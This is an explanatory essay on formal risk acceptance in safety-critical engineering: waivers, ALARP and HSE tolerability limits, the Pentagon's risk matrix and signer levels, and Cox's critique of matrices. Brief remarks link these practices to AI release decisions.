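# Formal risk acceptance, waivers and sign-off authority in safety-critical engineering, and what they could mean for AI release decisions

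## What it means to accept a risk formally

Formal risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by a person with the authority to make it, to go ahead with an activity despite a known danger that has not been removed. The practice is routine in aviation, defence, space flight, nuclear power and medicine, because no aircraft, reactor or drug is free of danger and somebody has to judge whether the remaining danger is small enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), the order that governs the agency's safety decisions, makes acceptance a separate step from analysis, assessment and mitigation.

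Engineers distinguish between a hazard and a risk, though everyday speech often treats them as the same. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a battery that can overheat. A risk is a judgement about that hazard. In the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for American weapons programmes, risk combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), the agency's binding rules on the subject, adds a third part, the scenario, which is the chain of events that leads from the source of the danger to the harm. The scenario matters because the same battery can burn on a charger in an empty warehouse or in the air above a playground, and each case needs a different remedy.

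Formal acceptance applies to residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the planned safeguards are in place. The acceptance authority is the person or office with the power to accept a risk of a given size. The Department of Defense defines "acceptable risk" as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition is a little circular, but it makes clear that a person makes the decision, informed by calculations.

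A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A waiver is written permission to proceed without meeting a requirement that still applies.

### A battery that can catch fire

An imaginary company plans to deliver parcels by drone over a suburb, making 400,000 flights a year. Its engineers know that a damaged lithium cell can overheat and ignite the cells next to it. They record the hazard in a log, along with the scenario they fear, in which the battery burns in flight and the drone falls and hurts somebody below.

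Next, the engineers estimate from bench tests that there will be one fire per 100,000 flights, and they guess that one burning drone in 50 would kill or seriously injure a person. That gives one such casualty per 5 million flights, or 0.08 a year, roughly one every twelve years.

Numbers like these deserve some suspicion, especially the "one in 50". The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) recounts a programme whose analysts worried over events with a probability of 10⁻⁴², while a single human error, with odds of around one in 1,000, nearly caused a disaster, mainly because they could not quantify it. The drone company's equivalent might be a mechanic who drops a battery and puts it back on the rack.

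Then they try to reduce the risk. The Department of Defense ranks remedies by effectiveness. The best is to design the hazard out, followed by changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, then safety devices, then warnings. Procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and a programme cannot record a hazard as eliminated by these last measures, however many it uses.

A battery that cannot burn would be too heavy to fly, so the drone engineers choose a sturdier cell, which cuts the fire rate to one per million flights. They also route the drones away from schools and busy streets, which they estimate lowers the chance that a burning drone hurts someone from one in 50 to one in 200. Expected casualties fall to 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. Part of that improvement depends on people following a procedure, because the routes reduce risk only while people keep to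 them.

Before the project began, the company's board set a criterion that no single hazard may kill or seriously injure people on the ground more than once a century on average. The first design failed that test by a factor of eight, and the new one passes by a factor of five. Passing would not by itself be enough in Britain, where a firm is legally expected to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). NASA also cautions that risks which each satisfy a criterion may still be unacceptable in combination. For example, ten hazards that each just meet the board's limit would together kill or seriously injure people once a decade on average.

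The company's design rules require the battery case to contain a fire for five minutes, but in tests it still holds for only three. The company needs a waiver to fly anyway. NASA treats a waiver that affects safety as a risk acceptance, with the same formality, even if the paperwork calls it something else. Under that approach, the person who accepts the battery risk should consider the weak case along with everything else about the battery.

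That person is the operations director, whom the board has authorised to accept risks of this size. NASA assigns each acceptance to one responsible individual and rules out committees. The signed record has to contain or cite:

- the technical and practical case for going ahead,
- the assumptions and constraints behind it,
- an evaluation of the combined risk,
- the criterion, and the reasons for thinking that the risk satisfies it.

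Independent engineers and safety officials, whom NASA calls technical authorities, also sign and state whether they agree. The Department of Defense requires acceptance before a programme exposes anyone to the hazard, so the director signs before the first drone flies over a garden.

She accepts the risk on condition that the routes stay as they are and mechanics retire each battery after 300 charges. Her acceptance lapses after twelve months or at the second battery fire, whichever comes first.

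Seven weeks later the drones have made 50,000 flights and two batteries have caught fire, both on frosty mornings. If the true rate were one fire per million flights, the chance of seeing two or more by now would be about one in 800. The accepted figure is almost certainly wrong, although two fires are thin evidence for any new one. At the observed rate of one fire per 25,000 flights, the expected toll is back at 0.08 casualties a year. The acceptance lapses, and the director has to ground the fleet or make a new decision on new evidence. Likewise, when experience in service shows that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, the Department of Defense requires the proper authority for its programmes to accept the revised risk.

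### Four histories of one accident

Suppose instead that a burning drone kills a man in his garden on the first cold morning. Investigators could find any of four histories behind the accident, and the scene would look the same in each case.

Perhaps nobody knew that cold damaged the cells. Nancy Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, describes a real case of this kind, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Each component worked as specified, and the problem was how the sensors in the landing legs interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines. She points out that engineers could simply have changed the software if they had known of that scenario. Nobody can formally accept a risk that nobody has thought of, so formal acceptance helps here only indirectly. The log and the list of assumptions let investigators see what the engineers had considered and where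 they stopped looking.

Alternatively, some people knew about the danger, but no one was responsible for it. A mechanic had noticed swollen batteries after cold nights and mentioned it to a colleague, but it went no further. NASA says that risk acceptance "can be deliberate or not", and that it is not deliberate when the implications of a decision stay hidden or overlooked, for instance because someone chose not to look into a possible risk beyond a first rough judgement. On that view, the company accepted the risk by flying, even though it never decided to.

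A formal procedure probably does the most good by giving the hazard an owner, who must then do something about it. The Air Force Safety Agency tells programme managers to either fix the problem or formally document acceptance of the added risk. It also helps to employ someone to ask about hazards. In one of the agency's examples, a safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would result in a command to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. The engineer checked with staff on two other aircraft that used the same system, and the Air Force quickly barred all of them from certain low-level missions until it had corrected the fault.

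A third possibility is that someone did accept the risk but had no authority to. A depot manager, behind on deliveries, heard about the swollen batteries and wrote back that it was fine to fly. There is a decision, and even a written one. But this manager answered for delivery times, could not have bought new batteries, and knew nothing of the other hazards the director was already carrying. NASA asks its technical authorities to confirm two things beyond the soundness of the technical case: that the risk itself is acceptable, and that accepting it lies within the manager's authority. If they disagree, the decision goes up a level. The depot manager's email would have failed that check. (In defence, a matrix of severity and probability settles how senior the signer must be.)

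In the last version, the director knew about the cold, had an estimate of its effect, and signed. The man still died, and her signature does not make the decision a good one. She may have trusted a poor estimate, or wanted the launch too much. But the investigators have an account written before anyone knew the outcome. They can use it to judge whether a sensible person would have signed on that evidence, and whether somebody later broke her conditions. In the other three cases, they must piece this together from old messages and the memories of people who have every reason to remember events favorably.

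### Certificates and lawsuits

Certifying that a design meets a standard is different from accepting a risk. A laboratory that certifies the drone's battery confirms that it passed certain tests, but doesn't judge whether anyone should fly the drone over gardens. Leveson notes that an engineer can establish how reliable a valve is by itself, but can't say whether the valve is safe without considering the system around it. She adds that standards record lessons from past mistakes, and that technology now often changes too quickly for such experience to accumulate. A certified battery can therefore leave a large residual risk, while a case that misses its five-minute requirement may leave a small one.

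Legal liability is a separate matter, decided by courts. In many countries the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if nobody was careless, so the drone company might have to pay under all four histories. The director's signature would not by itself move that liability onto her, and it would not shield the company. It would be evidence that could help either side, since it shows both that the company took care and that it knew about the risk. Because the signature could be used to show that knowledge, a cautious lawyer has some reason to prefer that nobody writes anything down, which is a real obstacle to formal risk acceptance.

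### Where the practice came from

American military engineers developed much of this procedure after a run of missile accidents. Leveson recounts that in the 1950s each designer on the Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of one component, and nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole system. The Air Force then put 71 Atlas F missiles into service, and four blew up in their silos within eighteen months. The Air Force had usually blamed pilots for accidents, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced many of the losses to design, operations and management.

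The Air Force's ballistic missile office issued a safety specification for whole missile systems in 1962, and in July 1969 the Pentagon turned its successor into a standard for all the services. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the next edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), introduced risk acceptance as a criterion. It had to introduce probability at the same time, because earlier documents had sorted hazards by severity alone. Nearly everything on a missile could kill someone, so severity alone gave a manager no basis for accepting one hazard and refusing another.

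In Britain, by contrast, a committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972 that the country had too much safety law, spread over too many statutes, and that this encouraged people to see safety as the inspector's job. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which gives employers a general duty to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Detailed rules remained, but a firm that creates a risk now has to judge it for itself and be able to defend that judgement.

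After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA hired Jerome Lederer to run safety and, according to Leveson, patterned much of its safety programme on the Air Force's. She reports that reliability engineering, which concentrates on failing parts, later replaced many of these practices. NASA made further reforms after each shuttle loss, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The board that investigated the Columbia loss urged NASA to make its technical authority independent of programme managers.

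The present rules, which require a single accountable signer, were already in force in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station and NASA judged it too risky to bring them home in it. NASA has since placed the flight in its most serious class of accident, Type A, Scientific American reported. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the failures in decision-making and leadership were more troubling than the hardware failures. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigation described leadership as "overly risk-tolerant" and that Isaacman spoke of schedule pressure and "decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts. Requiring one accountable person to sign evidently does not ensure that the person is in a fit state to judge the risk.

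The Pentagon's standard already applies this procedure to AI. As amended in September 2023, it requires weapons programmes to assess hazards from AI and autonomous systems along with all other hazards, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing. The companies that train the most capable commercial models follow a different process. They test the models before release, publish descriptions of the dangers they find, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and then release the models with safeguards, under rules that the companies have largely written themselves. If one of those dangers led to a disaster, the developer could hardly claim that nobody had known about it. Investigators would want to know who had accepted the risk and whether that person had the authority to do so.

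## How much risk may be accepted: ALARP and numerical limits

Whoever signs for a risk needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable, preferably one set before the project comes under schedule pressure. Engineers call such a rule a tolerability criterion. British law supplies a general one, ALARP, which weighs a risk against the cost of reducing it. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere have added numerical limits, but these limits apply to different quantities, such as one person's chance of dying in a year or the expected number of casualties from a rocket launch.

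### A death in a coal mine

ALARP goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who was killed when the side of an underground roadway fell in. Mining law required the owner to keep roadways secure so far as was "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that it could not shore up every roadway in every pit, but it lost. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

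The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 use the same phrase, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats that phrase and ALARP as the same test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives two deliberately easy examples. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

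Most firms never do this weighing themselves. HSE expects them to follow "relevant good practice", meaning the standards it recognises as satisfying the law for that kind of work. A firm that wants to depart from them has to show that its measures control the risk at least as well. Explicit comparisons of cost and risk are mostly for complex plants and new technologies.

### Three regions

ALARP by itself sets no upper limit on risk. If a safeguard cost enough, a firm could refuse to install it however much danger a worker was in. HSE first addressed this problem for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended showing the public how nuclear risks compared with others, and HSE published a document making that comparison in February 1988.

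HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the scheme to all industries and divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out an activity in the top, "unacceptable" region whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. People put up with risks in the middle, "tolerable" region for benefits such as jobs and electricity, on the understanding that somebody has assessed the risks properly, keeps them ALARP and reviews them periodically. Risks in the bottom, "broadly acceptable" region are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further reductions in these risks, although the legal duty to take any reasonably practicable measure still applies.

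HSE sets the boundaries by an individual's chance of dying in a year. The limit of tolerability is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk for society's benefit. Below 1 in 1,000,000, a risk is broadly acceptable for either group. By comparison, HSE puts a person's background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

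HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). These are averages, and some roofers surely faced much higher risks. Still, a limit more than ten times the average risk in whole industries does little to protect anyone, so most of the pressure to improve has to come from the ALARP duty, which applies below the limit.

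Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. A chemical works beside a housing estate might pose a small risk to each resident but still be able to kill dozens of them at once. HSE therefore regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided, after improvements and a discussion in Parliament, that the risk was just tolerable. HSE cautions that the figure may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

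HSE also does not intend any of these figures as "rigid benchmarks", but industry widely uses them to set targets. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice. Public feeling can also override the numbers. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government brought in licensing for adventure centres, even though the historical risk of death was low.

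### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose a chemical plant could have an accident that kills ten people, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. A better shut-off valve would cut that to 1 in 1,000,000, and the plant has 25 years left to run. The valve would avert, on average:

(0.00001 − 0.000001) × 10 deaths × 25 years = 0.00225 deaths

To compare this with a price, the firm needs a monetary value for each death averted. HSE used about £1 million in 2001. By 2008 the figure was £1.65 million, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since-withdrawn advice on major chemical sites. HSE stresses that this is not what society or a court would say a real person's life is worth. This example uses a round £2 million, which makes the valve's benefit £4,500.

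In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the firm would buy the valve only if it cost less than £4,500. Under ALARP, the firm multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. With a factor of 10, it must buy the valve at any price up to £45,000.

The factor of 10 is at the strict end for this plant. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major hazard sites, calls for a factor of at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region, but only 1 or 2 where a risk is close to broadly acceptable. Inspectors use their judgement for risks in between. If the ten potential victims are workers who are always on site, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the limit for workers. An inspector might accept a factor of, say, 3, and the firm would then have to spend up to £13,500.

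Now suppose that the engineers were too optimistic and both probabilities are a hundred times higher. The valve cuts the chance of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and averts 0.225 deaths, a benefit of £450,000. Each worker is now at the limit of tolerability, so the factor must be at least 10. At a factor of 10, the firm has to spend up to £4.5 million on the valve. If the ten people are neighbours instead, their risk is ten times the limit for the public, and the firm has to reduce it or shut the plant, whatever the valve costs.

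HSE tells its inspectors that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by "an order of magnitude or more". For the original plant, a tenfold error in either direction means the required spending could be anywhere from £4,500 to £450,000. The explosion that could kill 150 people is not an easy case either, because HSE doesn't say how likely it is. If the chance were one in a million a year, preventing it altogether for 25 years would be worth £7,500, and spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate.

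### Limits in other industries

American regulators have mostly set numerical targets for particular technologies. The table shows how their units differ from HSE's.

| Criterion | What it measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | One person's chance of death in a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, public | One person's chance of death in a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, large accidents | Yearly frequency of an accident at one site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
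| US nuclear safety goals (1986) | Added risk of death for people near a plant, as a share of the risk they already face | 0.1% |
| US launch rules (14 CFR 450.101), collective | Expected deaths and serious injuries among the public per launch | 0.0001 |
| US launch rules, individual | One member of the public's chance of death or serious injury per launch | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Large passenger aircraft | Frequency of each type of catastrophic failure per flight hour | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

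The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents. At American accident rates, this goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission applied the same fraction to cancer deaths within ten miles.

Aviation regulators derived their limit for catastrophic failures from past accident rates. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators guessed that an aircraft might have a hundred different potentially catastrophic failures and divided that tenth equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

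Whether the imaginary parcel drones from the first section are safe enough depends on which regulator's unit the company uses. Their first design would have killed or seriously injured one person per 5 million flights, or 0.08 people a year, which is eight times the board's limit. It would have passed the collective limit for rocket launches easily, because its risk per flight is 500 times lower than that limit. But a limit per launch works only because launches are rare. If the company made 400,000 flights a year, each just within the launch limit, it could expect 40 casualties a year. HSE's unit is the yearly risk to an individual. In a suburb of 20,000 people, the first design would put each resident at a risk of about 4 in a million a year, which is tolerable if it is ALARP.

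Regulators also use F-N curves, which plot the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). HSE's limit for 50 deaths is one point on such a graph, and its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites drew a line through that point. Along this line, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer, so the limit would be 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 or more deaths and 1 in 1,000 a year for 10 or more. The pessimistic version of the chemical plant lies exactly at the limit for 10 or more deaths.

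The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants has a steeper line, on which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. This treats one accident that kills 100 people as worse than ten accidents that kill 10 each. People do seem to react that way, but whether a regulator should is debatable. HSE noted in its guidance that research had questioned this extra weighting, and it preferred to use the expected number of deaths.

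### The burden of proof, and taking safeguards away

Under ALARP, the firm must show that it has done enough. Asquith put the onus on the mine owner, and section 40 of the 1974 Act puts it on the accused in a criminal trial. HSE's guidance for staff likewise starts from the presumption that a firm will adopt a safeguard unless it can show gross disproportion. If the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, the firm should lose. This considerably helps the people at risk, since the firm usually makes the estimates and pays for any safeguards those estimates require.

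A firm may try to use an ALARP argument to justify removing a safety measure. Suppose the chemical plant has installed its valve, which costs £1,000 a year to maintain and averts £180 worth of risk a year. A manager proposes removing it because the saving is more than five times the loss. This resembles an ALARP argument but is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 10, the firm has to keep maintaining the valve until upkeep costs more than £1,800 a year.

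HSE makes it harder still to remove a safeguard. It tells inspectors that controls should be relaxed only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or when far fewer people are at risk. Inspectors may not accept a less protective option merely because it is much cheaper. A firm also has to count any risk it moves onto other people. For example, storing a dangerous chemical in drums instead of one large tank may protect the neighbours, but it increases the danger to the workers who change the drums.

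HSE's guide for staff allows an exception that seems hard to reconcile with all this. A firm that voluntarily went beyond good practice may drop back to it. This is understandable, because firms would hesitate to try extra measures if they could never undo them. But the reasoning depends heavily on the official standard being good enough, so inspectors should probably check that before they agree.

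### How gross is "gross"?

Asquith did not say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has never defined it. Some judges doubt that "gross" belongs in the test. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. The firm at the chemical plant would have to buy a £20,000 valve only if the test requires gross disproportion.

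The dispute became political in November 2025, when John Fingleton, who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, argued that the law should require measures to be merely "proportionate". *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) states that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and that no other country uses gross disproportion. Fingleton wanted the new test to consider, among other things, whether a safeguard might prevent a desirable activity from going ahead. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, by the lawyer Nail (2025), points out that the change would apply far beyond reactors because the 1974 Act covers nearly every employer.

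Fingleton's best evidence concerns a radiation target. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) started from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year and assumed that the risk of death rises by 5% per sievert of radiation, even at tiny doses. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. By the same arithmetic, that dose carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,700, which is over HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public. Either the calculation overstates the danger of small doses or the target holds nuclear sites to a far lower risk than people already live with. Officially, ONR's inspectors need not press for doses below the target, but Fingleton found that both companies and inspectors had come to treat it as a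 goal.

He also describes Hitachi-GE's attempt to get approval for a boiling water reactor with an established design. Inspectors questioned how high the design lifted spent fuel, and one alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original design after much delay. The company also added expensive air filters that reduced the radiation dose from emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. On ONR's assumptions, that lowers a person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million.

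These cases are weak evidence against the gross disproportion test. Fingleton calls the alternatives to the fuel design grossly disproportionate, so the existing test would have ruled them out if the inspectors had applied it. The filters would almost certainly have failed it too. He reports that most ALARP assessments in the industry are qualitative, and that companies often add safeguards because that seems easier than arguing with the regulator. A new legal definition would not by itself change that habit. There is also a practical case for keeping a large factor, because estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by ten times or more, and a firm has an interest in a low estimate.

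In March 2026 the UK government agreed with much of Fingleton's diagnosis but did not adopt his wording. It promised instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, to consult by the summer and to settle any changes by the end of the year. It also planned an expert panel, due to report by June, on how the nuclear industry should apply the three regions. The regions themselves and the legal dose limits were outside the panel's remit.

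The work soon fell behind schedule. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including those on risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. ONR has meanwhile issued a policy reminding inspectors that good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law does not prescribe it. It consulted over the summer on new safety assessment principles and expected to publish them in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

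Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex do not accept that the reforms leave safety unaffected. They argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government is relying on assumption instead of evidence and playing down the risks.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculations so far all need a probability, and for a new technology there may be no sensible way to get one. HSE distinguishes two cases. In the first, which it calls ignorance, nobody has thought of the hazard, and the remedies are to consult widely and publish the reasoning early so that outsiders can find the gaps. In the second, uncertainty, people know what might go wrong but can't say how likely it is or how bad it would be.

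When the probability of an accident is unknown, HSE usually relies on good practice. A factory that fits the recognised guard to a machine doesn't need to know how often an unguarded one would injure someone. This works well for familiar dangers because people have already learned from the accidents. For a new danger, there may be no established good practice. HSE then tells firms to apply whatever existing practice fits and to compare risk with cost for the remainder, which again requires the unknown probability.

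HSE's second answer is the precautionary principle, which it applies where there is good reason to think serious harm might occur and the evidence is too uncertain to evaluate the possible outcomes with confidence. The good reason can be a resemblance to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would happen. HSE then constructs credible scenarios, ranging from a likely worst case to the worst case possible, and regulates as though they were true. For example, it would treat a chemical that might cause cancer as one that does. When uncertainty is large, inspectors expect a firm to adopt any measure that looks reasonable, without waiting for a calculation to show that it is worthwhile.

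Engineers can sometimes judge a design without estimating a probability. HSE says it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions boiling coolant speeds up the nuclear reaction, which boils more coolant. The design would be unacceptable however rarely those conditions were expected to arise. In aviation, showing by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without one. Regulators therefore forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Nobody knows how to express software errors as a failure rate, so regulators require a more rigorous development process when an error could do more harm.

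Numerical limits and ALARP are both harder to apply to losses with no clear upper bound. If the line through HSE's 50-death point continued far enough, an accident that killed all 8 billion people alive would be tolerable at a frequency of 1 in 800 billion a year, and nobody could ever show that an activity met that limit. In the ALARP calculation, with £2 million per death and a factor of 10, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing everyone would justify spending £160 million a year to remove it, and a one-in-a-million chance would justify £160 billion. Evidence is unlikely to distinguish between those two probabilities, and neither sum includes any value for future generations. AI developers who set thresholds for catastrophic harm have the same difficulty.

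HSE does allow for refusing such risks outright. It believes society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood", and it places an activity in the unacceptable region if nobody can find controls that they would trust to work in practice. The second test needs no number, so it is more useful for a new technology than any of the limits in the table. But somebody must judge how far to trust the controls, and HSE has little experience of refusing activities on this ground. Its examples of outright bans are old and narrow, such as Britain's 1967 ban on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen.

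## Who may accept a risk: matching the size of the risk to the rank of the signer

Somebody has to apply a tolerability criterion to each risk, and organisations differ on who that should be. Most sort risks by size and send the larger ones to more senior people. If every decision went to the chief executive, minor hazards such as loose handrails would take up too much of their time. If any project manager could accept any risk, the people under most pressure to finish would decide whether it was safe to do so. American weapons programmes follow an unusually explicit version of this sorting procedure.

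### The Pentagon's matrix

The Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has a programme begin by putting each hazard into one of four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
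- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate damage to the environment, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

Next, the programme chooses a probability level. The standard defines these levels in words. An "occasional" accident is likely to happen sometime in the life of an item, and a "remote" one is unlikely but possible. Under the standard, numbers are preferable where a programme has representative data, and an appendix suggests some. The table shows these suggested numbers and the risk level the standard assigns to each pairing.

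| Probability level | Chance over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
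| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that the programme has removed altogether. A programme may use a different matrix if its service formally approves it, but must derive that matrix from this one.

### Who signs

The programme manager may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top procurement official of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

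The standard's 2012 text refers readers to a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.02, for the list of these officials. Since November 2020 the list has been in DoDI 5000.88, *Engineering of Defense Systems*, which kept the same three levels. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace programme executive officers, who are the middle level of signer.

All these signers work on the buying side, and other people will fly or drive what they buy. A representative of the users must therefore formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The representative is a command designated to speak for the users when a system enters service, or the command responsible for the exposed people and equipment during a test. It must be at an equivalent level to the signer, which presumably makes it easier to refuse. Medium and low risks don't need formal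 concurrence, although the representative is supposed to take part throughout. The programme manager, who also answers for the programme's cost and schedule, decides whether to accept those risks.

The signer has to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, because a later signature can't protect a test pilot who has already flown with a doubtful ejection seat. It is also much easier to refuse early. Before the first flight, a refusal delays the programme, but once 200 aircraft are in service, it means grounding the fleet and explaining why anyone allowed it to fly.

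Each assessment covers one configuration of hardware and software in one event, such as a test or the system's entry into service. A prototype that test pilots fly over a desert poses different risks from a production model that new pilots fly over a town, even if the two look identical. One system may therefore need several acceptances over its life. The government keeps a record of the accepted configuration for as long as the system exists, so investigators can check whether a crashed aircraft matched it.

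As in aviation, software gets a separate procedure. The programme rates software by the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has over the hardware, and this rating determines how much analysis and testing it needs. Under the standard, omitting any of this work for the most critical software counts as a high risk. The manager must then either pay for the work or ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk. This seems a sensible way to handle unknown risks, because skipping a test makes sign-off harder to get.

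### One hazard or two

Suppose there is a 1.5 in 1,000 chance, over each aircraft's life, that fuel will leak onto a hot engine, destroying the aircraft and killing its crew. The hazard is catastrophic in severity and occasional in probability, so the risk is high and the acquisition executive must decide whether to accept it.

An engineer then points out that the fuel could escape at either of two couplings, which contribute equally to the risk. The programme now records two hazards, each with a probability of 0.75 in 1,000. Each is classed as remote, which makes each risk serious, so the programme executive officer may sign for both. The aircraft is as dangerous as before, with 0.6 expected losses in a fleet of 400 under either description.

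There can be honest reasons to split a hazard. The couplings may need different repairs, and a hazard log that lumped them together would be less useful to the engineers. It is therefore hard to tell from the log whether somebody split a hazard to avoid a senior signature.

The trick has limits because the remote level is so wide. To get the same leak down to medium risk, the programme would have to divide it into more than 1,500 hazards, and somebody would notice. An easier way to cross the first boundary is for an analyst to revise an estimate from 1.1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000. Such estimates are so rough that nobody could show the new figure was worse than the old one. This is probably the more common problem.

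One remedy is to add up the risks from all the hazards that lead to the same accident before deciding who signs. NASA does something like this for some decisions, such as those that depend on the total probability of losing a crew, though it concedes that adding up risks isn't always practical. It also says that people one level above the unit that first found a risk are generally best placed to see whether it affects other units. For example, a programme executive officer who received reports of two leaks in the same fuel system on the same day could reasonably ask whether there was a third.

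### Cox's objection

A more basic problem is that risk matrices often can't show which of two risks is larger. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks often fall in the same cell, and a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks as the larger. Cox named an earlier edition of the Pentagon's standard among those that had made matrices popular, and found little research on whether they improved decisions.

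The Pentagon's matrix can easily rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. A hazard that could destroy $10 million of equipment, with a probability of 1.1 in 1,000, is rated a high risk, and its expected loss is $11,000. A hazard that could destroy a $500 million aircraft, with a probability of 0.9 in 1,000, gets the lower rating of serious, although its expected loss is $450,000, about 40 times as much. The top severity category has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one person is rated as equally severe as one that kills 300.

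Cox shows that a risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order when the more frequent ones do less damage, which is common in practice. Suppose a simple matrix scores frequency and damage from 0 to 1 and calls anything above 0.5 high, and that each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and damage of 0.15 has one high score and one low score, so the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 has two low scores, so the matrix rates it low. But multiplying frequency by damage gives 0.09 for the "medium" hazard and 0.14 for the "low" one. The same reversal happens for every pair of medium and low hazards, so a manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random.

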